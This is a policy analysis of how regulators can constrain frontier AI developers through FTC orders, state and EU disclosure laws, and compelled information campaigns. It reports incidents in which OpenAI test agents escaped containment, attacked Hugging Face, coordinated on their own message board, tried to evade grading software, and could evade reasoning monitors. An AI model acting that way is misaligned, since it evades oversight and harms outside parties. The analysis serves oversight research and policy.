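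Much of this was already in place. OpenAI had a safety and security committee under Kolter, and said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release. The conditions mainly made it harder for OpenAI to weaken the arrangement later. That has some value at a fast-growing company whose investors want a return, but outsiders can't easily tell whether directors disregard profits when they vote.

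The conditions were in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but they did not prevent the attack. If OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face, the committee is very unlikely to have known sooner. A power to halt releases also does little about a test that is already running. To reduce this risk, the committee would have to review dangerous experiments before they begin and receive automatic alerts when agents leave their test environment.

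### Orders that follow an executive

Some orders bind the people who run a company as well as the company. Drizly, an alcohol delivery service owned by Uber, had a data breach in 2020 that exposed the personal information of about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, were warned about security problems two years before the breach but did not fix them. The order, which became final in January 2023, required Drizly to destroy data it did not need and set up a detailed security programme.

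The order also applied to Rellas personally. If he takes a senior role with responsibility for security at another company that collects information from more than 25,000 people, he must make sure that company has a security programme too. Christine Wilson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to naming him because she thought the agency was second-guessing how a chief executive divides his attention. Uber closed Drizly in March 2024, so the order may affect Rellas for longer than it affected the company.

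An order like this would suit an industry where senior staff often leave to found new companies. It might also make executives take a risk more seriously than they would if shareholders only had to pay a fine. But the FTC would have to show that the executive took part in the unlawful practice or had the authority to control it. That could be difficult at a large developer, where hundreds of people design and run tests.

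The 2019 settlement with Facebook instead made its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify every quarter that the company had the required privacy programme. A false certificate could bring him personal penalties. Even with this requirement in place, the FTC accused the company in May 2023 of violating that order as well, alleging, among other things, that it had misled parents about a messaging app for children.

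### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

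Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies have received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. By early December, the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

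The agency's general power over unfair or deceptive practices would allow several kinds of order, each with its own weakness.

| Possible order | Earlier example | What it could require of a frontier developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop making unsupported claims | Workado, 2025 | Evidence for any advertised safeguard | The developer could simply advertise less |
| Run a safety programme | Drizly, 2023 | Set tests, limits on risky experiments, a named person in charge | A vague programme may be unenforceable, and a precise one may go out of date |
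| Make executives certify compliance | Facebook, 2019 | Regular signed statements about safeguards | An executive may honestly certify a programme that does not work |
| Delete a model | Everalbum, 2021 | Destruction of a model linked to the violation | The developer may be able to build an equally dangerous one |

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate on general writing in tests. The agency ordered the company to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. A similar case against a frontier developer might be the easiest to prove, because the FTC would only have to compare the company's claims to customers with its own test results. Such a case would have less effect on a company that made no promises about its internal experiments.

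The FTC would probably rely on its power over unfair practices to order a safety programme without proving deception. It would need to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The agency could argue that injury to people whose data sits on a hacked server meets this standard. A developer might reply that a contained test that harmed nobody does not meet it, even if the test revealed a dangerous ability.

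The FTC's view of deception could also work against some safeguards. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which steering a model's answers towards aims that users did not expect would probably count as deceiving customers. Clear disclosure would avoid liability, so a developer that openly refuses questions about making pathogens should face little risk, but one that secretly made its model give worse answers to them might be liable. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the policy would violate developers' free speech rights.

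### Orders that have affected frontier safety practice

The clearest case of a developer changing a frontier model's safeguards under government pressure is the classifier Anthropic trained before Fable 5 returned. No published conduct order required the classifier, so Anthropic could loosen it without breaching any published term.

Officials have since tried to set a rule for the whole industry. In early October the Super Intelligence Force, a group that President Trump created and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix the cause, according to Curi. But Perez points out that the president's June executive order bars the government from using its section on frontier models to require approval of new models. The government might therefore have to enforce the rule through other powers, such as export controls or its own contracts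 with developers.

California's case against OpenAI could lead more directly to a binding order on frontier safety. If the state wins, the judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test agents, alert a responsible person when an agent escapes, and shut down the test within a fixed time. The state could then check compliance by staging an escape without warning the team on duty and timing how long the agents keep running.

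## Laws and orders that make developers disclose information

A developer that decides what to publish can leave out a lot. California alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to state investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, people who relied on OpenAI's public reports knew of at most about a third of the incidents.

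Mandated disclosure takes three forms. A law can require every large developer to publish certain documents, whether or not it has done anything wrong. After a developer breaks a rule, a court or regulator can order it to disclose something specific. A developer may also have to report confidentially to officials, so that they learn details that would help attackers or competitors if made public.

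### What California requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. The text that the California Legislature passed requires the framework to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

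The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card, the document that developers usually publish with a new model.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From January 2027, the office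 will give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals.

The definition of an incident leaves out some alarming events. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer might not have to report it. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

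The attack on Hugging Face might have fit that last category. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, set up their own message board and tried to evade the software grading them. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. But Pho reported that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

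Under SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send that version to the state.

### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

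The wording differs slightly between California and New York. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. If New York enforces the requirement for detail, a vague framework could be lawful in California but not in New York.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so a shorter deadline would not have made OpenAI report the July attack. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which could cover near misses and thefts of model weights.

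New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have let the state's Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version has no such rule, although the new office may require developers to send it their frameworks. Large developers must also file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, though having to file it beforehand resembles a licence requirement.

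AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. If more states follow with different definitions and deadlines, developers will have to classify the same incident under several sets of rules.

### What the EU requires

The EU requires developers to disclose more detail to its regulator than California does, but less to the public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and, for most providers, the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

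Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published by the Commission in July 2025 explains how. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

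Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and, normally before a model goes on the market, a detailed report on its risks. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive information.

Signatories have two days to file a first incident report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, so the code comes closer than SB 53 to covering an attack like the one in July. But the dispute over the Act's research exemption applies here too.

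| What the developer discloses | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Full version to the AI Office, and a public summary where needed |
| Report on a new model | Published by the release date | Published by the release date | Full version to the AI Office, normally before release, and a public summary where needed |
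| Training data | Published summary, under a separate law | Not covered by the RAISE Act | Published summary |
| Serious incidents | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the AI Office within two to 15 days |

### A disclosure order in Texas

Texas used disclosure as a remedy in September 2024, in a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine.

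For five years, Pieces must explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about its products' training data, known limitations, and uses that could harm patients. A hospital can act on this information by checking more summaries by hand or choosing another supplier.

The settlement does not require Pieces to make its software more accurate. Pieces could comply by dropping its figures from its advertising, though it would still have to disclose the product's limitations. An order like this works best when the customer knows enough to ask further questions, as a large hospital usually does.

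### Alleged breaches of SB 53

Because developers write their own frameworks, most disputes so far have been about what a company promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has made several of the accusations in these disputes.

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do (Fortune, 2026). The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". But Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's research, that OpenAI has no robust way to test whether a model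 can work this independently. This ambiguity left OpenAI free to release the model, and no independent body could settle the dispute beforehand.

The nonprofit's later accusation is more serious. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it said explained how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The company promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for cyber offence; for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; for harmful manipulation; and for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

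OpenAI published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, but that framework has no category for loss of control. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, SB 53 appears to require it to summarize the result in the transparency report. Otherwise, OpenAI seems to have broken its newer framework.

OpenAI's best defense may be that it covered the subject under another heading. In Astra's system card, OpenAI disclosed that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to. A court would have to decide whether this disclosure amounts to the assessment OpenAI had promised. The company may also have given the tiers to the EU's AI Office, since the code of practice uses the same four categories. Doing so could satisfy the code, but SB 53 requires publication.

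No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In September, the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law, Xinhua reports.

There is even less evidence about compliance with the EU code, because the Commission has only begun to enforce the rules behind it. Outsiders can do little to check compliance themselves, because the full reports are confidential.

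### When a binding promise leads to a weaker one

Requiring developers to keep their published promises gives them a reason to promise less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic promised less just before SB 53 took effect. The company already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause development if it could not meet certain safety standards. It published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. This document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

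In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he does not think the company gave in to it. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to competitors that had made no such commitment, so SB 53 was probably not the main cause.

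By contrast, OpenAI's legal framework covers loss of control and its voluntary one does not, so the law and the EU code probably led the company to promise more on that subject. Whether it kept the promise is now in dispute.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write minimum standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standard. A minimum standard could keep much of that flexibility, for example by requiring every framework to state what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold, without specifying the threshold.

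Someone also has to check that the developer did what it said. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not require them.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. Their index has 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the sources of its training data, the computing power it used, or how it monitors misuse. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. The researchers invite developers to submit information, then check it against the criteria.

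The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 points in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that it had fallen to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers made many indicators harder to satisfy and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. The average therefore does not by itself show that a typical developer became 18 points more secretive. Meta's fall is better evidence of greater secrecy, though the new indicators also affected its score.

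The 2025 edition appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging the law. It is also a poor measure of safety, because a company earns points for describing its data, labour and energy use, and could score well while reporting that its model is dangerous. IBM's score of 95 is very little evidence about frontier-level risk, because its models are not among the most capable.

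### Restaurant grades, factory emissions and tap water

Other industries have had disclosure laws for much longer. The best-known success comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began making restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

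Closer study did not support the health result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

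Higher inspection scores are also weak evidence, because inspectors can become more generous when a grade matters. Jin and Leslie found that scores clustered just above the cut-off for an A. AI developers have more opportunity to inflate their scores than restaurants do, because they choose many of their own tests and grade the results.

Disclosure has a more encouraging record with toxic chemicals. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that polluters' share prices fell when the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade.

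Some of that fall appeared only in companies' reports. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with air monitor readings and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions companies had claimed. Factories that use less than a set amount of a chemical do not have to report it. Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below that threshold. SB 53's threshold has a similar weakness, because a developer might produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 calculations, for example by training it on a larger model's answers.

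The most encouraging evidence comes from tap water. From the late 1990s, water suppliers had to tell customers each year about contaminants and violations, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) found that larger suppliers in Massachusetts cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Customers could not switch suppliers, but they could complain, and many suppliers answered to local politicians.

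### Who can act on a safety report

In each of these cases, disclosure could work only if somebody understood the information and had some power over the company. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes accountability as needing someone who provides information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow. When a developer handles all three itself, it has a conflict of interest and nobody outside can force a change.

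SB 53 clearly requires developers to disclose information, but it is weaker in providing a forum to review that information and weaker still in imposing consequences. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but cannot restrict a model. The state can penalise a developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own framework, but a developer that honestly reports a serious danger and follows a lax framework has complied with the law.

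Customers will not fill this gap. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window can avoid getting ill by eating elsewhere, but someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription is no safer from a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's exposure to the July attack did not depend on which chatbot it used. Investors, insurers and large business customers have more influence, but they would need figures they can compare, as they could with tonnes of toxic waste. One developer's "critical" rating for cyber risk has no agreed equivalent at another.

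Disclosure requirements can also change how a company's own staff make decisions. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and an officer at one lender told a researcher that this makes designers of scoring systems ask which factors they would be comfortable defending in public. Other analysts whom O'Shaughnessy cites think the notices are of little use to consumers. Both could be right, since an engineer who has to write down why a test is safe may notice that it isn't, even if no outsider reads the document.

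SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, so they can tell the Attorney General about such problems when the developer's published report leaves them out. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, and must normally share those concerns with directors every quarter.

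Published evidence can also prompt officials to act, which is one of Ziosi's hopes for SB 53. OpenAI's announcement of the July attack, which no disclosure law prompted, led to investigations and California's lawsuit. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long, but an escape that harms nobody outside the company would leave no outside victim to detect it.

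### Free-speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Courts review other compelled speech much more strictly.

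Two rulings from 2024 show how disclosure laws can fail in court. After Musk's company X sued, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court considered such reports to be opinions on contested political subjects. In a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, the same court blocked a requirement to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

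A developer could cite the NetChoice ruling to challenge SB 53, which also makes companies write about the harm their products might cause. California would reply that it is asking about the developer's own product, and that nobody disputes that a biological attack is harmful. It could add that SB 53 lets each company describe its own approach. This is a reasonable defence, but a judge might be less likely to accept it if the state dictated which risks a company must discuss and in what terms.

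xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. They have to describe the sources, the amount of data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified its supposed secrets in enough detail. The ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

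Disclosure ordered after a breach is easier to defend because the authority can identify the misleading statement that the order corrects, and in a settlement like the one with Pieces, the company has agreed to the terms. But the disclosure comes after customers have relied on the statement.

The FTC issued a proposed policy on steering a model's answers on July 1, 2026, under an executive order from President Trump, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026). In it, the agency warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they change their models' outputs to comply with state laws such as Colorado's, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports.

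SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly outside this dispute, because they require developers to produce documents, not to make their models give particular answers. A conflict could still arise over redactions. If a developer secretly weakened its model's answers about pathogens and redacted that fact from its framework on public safety grounds, state law might allow the redaction, while the FTC could treat the omission as deceptive.

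### What the documents reveal about frontier-level risk

The published documents are most informative about what a released model can do. Astra's system card reports that OpenAI considers the model able to carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own, and that it might evade a monitor the company relies on. This information is useful to a government deciding how urgently to protect hospitals or power stations, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it.

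Published summaries are less informative about whether the safeguards work. A summary gives the developer's conclusion but usually too little of the evidence for an outsider to test it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has found that Anthropic withheld some of the most informative evidence from the public. More detail would help outsiders judge the safeguards, but it could also help an attacker get around them. A confidential report to an expert authority therefore makes more sense than publication for this kind of evidence, provided that the authority can check the report and act on it.

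The largest gap concerns unreleased models. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and letting outsiders test the model doesn't count. If the company keeps its most capable model for its own staff, it sends California a confidential summary of whatever risk assessments it has carried out, normally every three months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face finished in two and a half days, so a summary on that schedule could arrive long after a similar attack had ended.

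## Orders to run a public information campaign

Few people read a developer's privacy notice, and fewer read its safety framework. A mandatory campaign can reach people who haven't looked for the information. Italy's data protection authority has twice ordered OpenAI to run such a campaign. OpenAI did far less than the authority wanted in response to the first order. Its appeal suspended the second order, which a court then annulled. No other AI developer is known to have received such an order.

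### The campaign OpenAI was supposed to run in 2023

In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority set nine conditions for lifting its suspension of ChatGPT. Eight concerned OpenAI's website, age checks and handling of data. The ninth required OpenAI to run a non-promotional campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online by May 15, after agreeing the content with the authority. OpenAI had to tell Italians that it had probably collected their personal data to train its models, and that they could find the details and ask for deletion on its website.

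Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, gives the authority's account of what followed. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave an interview to *La Repubblica*'s business supplement. OpenAI also bought space in one day's print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and put up a web page. It had started on an educational video, which it hoped to finish with the authority and release through the authority's channels.

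OpenAI had not agreed any of this beforehand with the authority, which objected strongly. The company then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the authority replied that it could not judge the reach of the social media plans from what OpenAI had sent, and that the press and television plans fell below its expectations. It also refused to let OpenAI use the authority's logo. OpenAI argued that it had been given little more than a month, had to find a budget, and was a small organisation with little experience of public campaigns. It said that at worst it had misread the order.

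The authority wanted the campaign to reach a wide audience because most of the people affected did not use ChatGPT. The service had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, about 3% of the population, but OpenAI might have collected data about anyone whose personal information was publicly available online. A notice inside the app would have missed nearly all of those people.

The timing of the conditions also weakened the authority's leverage, because ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, 17 days before the campaign was due. The authority had reserved the right to take further urgent measures, but it responded with a fine almost 18 months later.

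### The order of November 2024

The fine was €15 million, or about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The authority attributed €5.68 million of this to the failure to run the first campaign properly and €320,000 to the failure to report a data breach to the authority. The remaining €9 million was for failings in the legal basis for training and the information given to people, and for the lack of age checks.

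The authority also ordered a new campaign, this time for six months. Garante Privacy (2024) announced on December 20 that it was using Article 166(7) of Italy's privacy code for the first time. This provision let it order the campaign as a sanction in addition to the fine.

The campaign had to teach the public how ChatGPT works and how OpenAI collects data about users and non-users for training. It also had to explain people's rights, especially the rights to object to the use of their data and to have it deleted. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan. Once the authority approved the content, OpenAI would have 45 days to start. Within 60 days of finishing, OpenAI had to report on how it had run the campaign and how it was handling people's requests.

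That report would have let the authority check whether people could use the rights the campaign described. But the order set no minimum budget or audience, so the authority would have had to negotiate both when it reviewed the plan. In 2023, the two sides had failed to agree on what counted as a sufficient campaign.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled it

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. Filing the appeal automatically suspended the campaign order, and in March 2025 the court also suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, which concerned jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

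Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles data across several countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Italian authority began formal proceedings and almost nine months before the Italian authority issued the fine.

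The Italian authority sent Ireland only the continuing violations and kept those that had ended by February 2024, arguing that it could still punish them. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first has already made a final decision. The board wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and the judge took that word to mean that finished ones could move too. She added that jurisdiction should not depend on whether a violation has ended, because a court would then have to examine the merits before it knew who was entitled to decide them.

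The court therefore did not consider OpenAI's tenth ground, that the campaign was disproportionate and that the authority had not properly justified it. The ruling gives no guidance on whether a regulator with jurisdiction could order the same campaign.

In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged violations. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, law professor Theodore Christakis and data protection lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that it can. They argue that Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's establishment there, which did not exist until after the conduct had ended, so perhaps nobody can punish that conduct. They point out that about a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by setting one up and having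 it recognised before any authority reached a decision.

In early June the Italian authority could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). No appeal is publicly known. The authority's website says it has removed the decision "temporarily", so it may not have accepted defeat. Ireland has not announced a formal inquiry into ChatGPT's launch. There is no sign that any part of the six-month campaign ran, so Italians got only the interview, the one-day advertisements and the web page of May 2023.

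### Korea's orders to publish a sanction

South Korea uses a much lighter version. When its privacy regulator sanctioned Kakao Pay and Apple over the data behind Alipay's scoring model, it also ordered both companies to publicly announce that it had sanctioned them. An order like this is easy to obey and to check because it needs no media plan and the regulator has already established the facts the company must state.

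Its reach is narrower because most of the people affected did not use Apple devices and had no reason to look for a notice from Apple. The notice also came after the data transfers had ended, so readers could do little except complain or close an account. The Seoul court's ruling against Kakao Pay, now under appeal, also upheld the publication order.

### What happened when Listerine had to correct its advertising

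There are no known evaluations of compelled information campaigns about AI. The closest evidence comes from corrective advertising, in which a company that has misled the public must pay for advertisements that correct the false impression.

Warner-Lambert had advertised its mouthwash, Listerine, as helping with colds and sore throats since 1921. In 1975 the FTC ordered the company to say in its next $10 million of Listerine advertising that the product would not prevent colds or sore throats or make them milder. The company had spent about that much on Listerine advertising in an average year. On television, the correction had to appear on screen while a voice read it out, with no music or other sound.

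A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1977. The court accepted that a correction is justified when false advertising has helped create a belief that will outlast the advertising. But it removed the correction's opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising", because the company had not deceived people deliberately enough to deserve the humiliation.

Warner-Lambert ran the corrections from September 1978 to February 1980 and used them to promote Listerine. In one commercial, the company admitted in a subordinate clause that Listerine did not help with colds, then claimed it worked better than a rival brand against onion breath.

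Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis (1984), in *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"*, reviewed the results of the Listerine campaign, including surveys for the FTC before, during and after it. People used 40% less mouthwash for colds and sore throats. Yet 39% of Listerine users still used it that way, and 57% still considered it an important reason for choosing a brand. A year and a half of corrections changed behaviour noticeably, but much of the belief that the company had spent more than 50 years building remained. Everyone in the country could see the campaign, so there was no comparison group to show how much use would have fallen without it.

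### The tobacco companies' court-ordered statements

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the largest US cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not make the companies give up $280 billion in past profits, because the law in the case allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the design of cigarettes to deliver nicotine, and second-hand smoke.

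The companies fought over the wording for 11 years. The same appeals court struck out a line saying they had "deliberately deceived the American public", because admitting past lies would not prevent new ones. The final text still said they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive. From November 2017, the companies ran the text as full-page advertisements in about 50 newspapers, and on network television five times a week for a year. The commercials showed plain text on a plain background while a flat voice read it aloud.

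In a national survey in early 2018, 40.6% of US adults and 50.5% of smokers said they had seen the tobacco industry's court-ordered anti-smoking statements (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019, *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*). People with less education, who are more likely to smoke, were less likely to have seen them. Some respondents may have confused the statements with other anti-smoking advertising.

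By 2017 most Americans already knew that smoking causes cancer, so few people would have learned this from the health message. The statements on "light" cigarettes and nicotine probably contained more that was new to people. Smoking among US adults was 14.0% in 2017 and 13.7% in 2018, a difference that could be due to sampling error, and no known study has isolated the statements' effect on the number of smokers.

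A public agency got clearer results from its own campaign. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran advertisements for three months in which former smokers described their amputations, strokes and other illnesses. McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013) found that 78% of smokers remembered seeing the campaign on television. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%. This study had no unexposed group either. But the agency designed its campaign to make people quit, while the tobacco companies had good reason to make theirs forgettable. A regulator that orders a campaign about AI might therefore do better to make the developer pay for it and have someone else write and produce it. In Italy, by contrast, OpenAI would have drafted the campaign and the authority would have approved it.

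### Informing users, shaming the company and changing what it builds

A compelled campaign could work in three ways, and the evidence for each is different.

Informing people has the best support. Listerine users changed their behavior, which was easy because they only had to stop using mouthwash for colds. The rights in the Italian campaign were harder to use because people had to find and fill in a form. Suppose the campaign had reached 40% of Italians, the same share of American adults that the tobacco statements reached, and one in 20 of those Italians had objected. About 1.2 million people, or 2% of the population, would then have gained some protection, but only from future training.

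Shame is harder to measure. US judges have limited how much these orders shame companies by removing the most humiliating words from both the Listerine and the tobacco orders, and constitutional protection against compelled speech limits it further. Korea's publication orders rely more on shame, because the notice is mainly about the company's punishment. Executives may well dislike publishing such a notice, but there is no good evidence that it makes them run the company differently.

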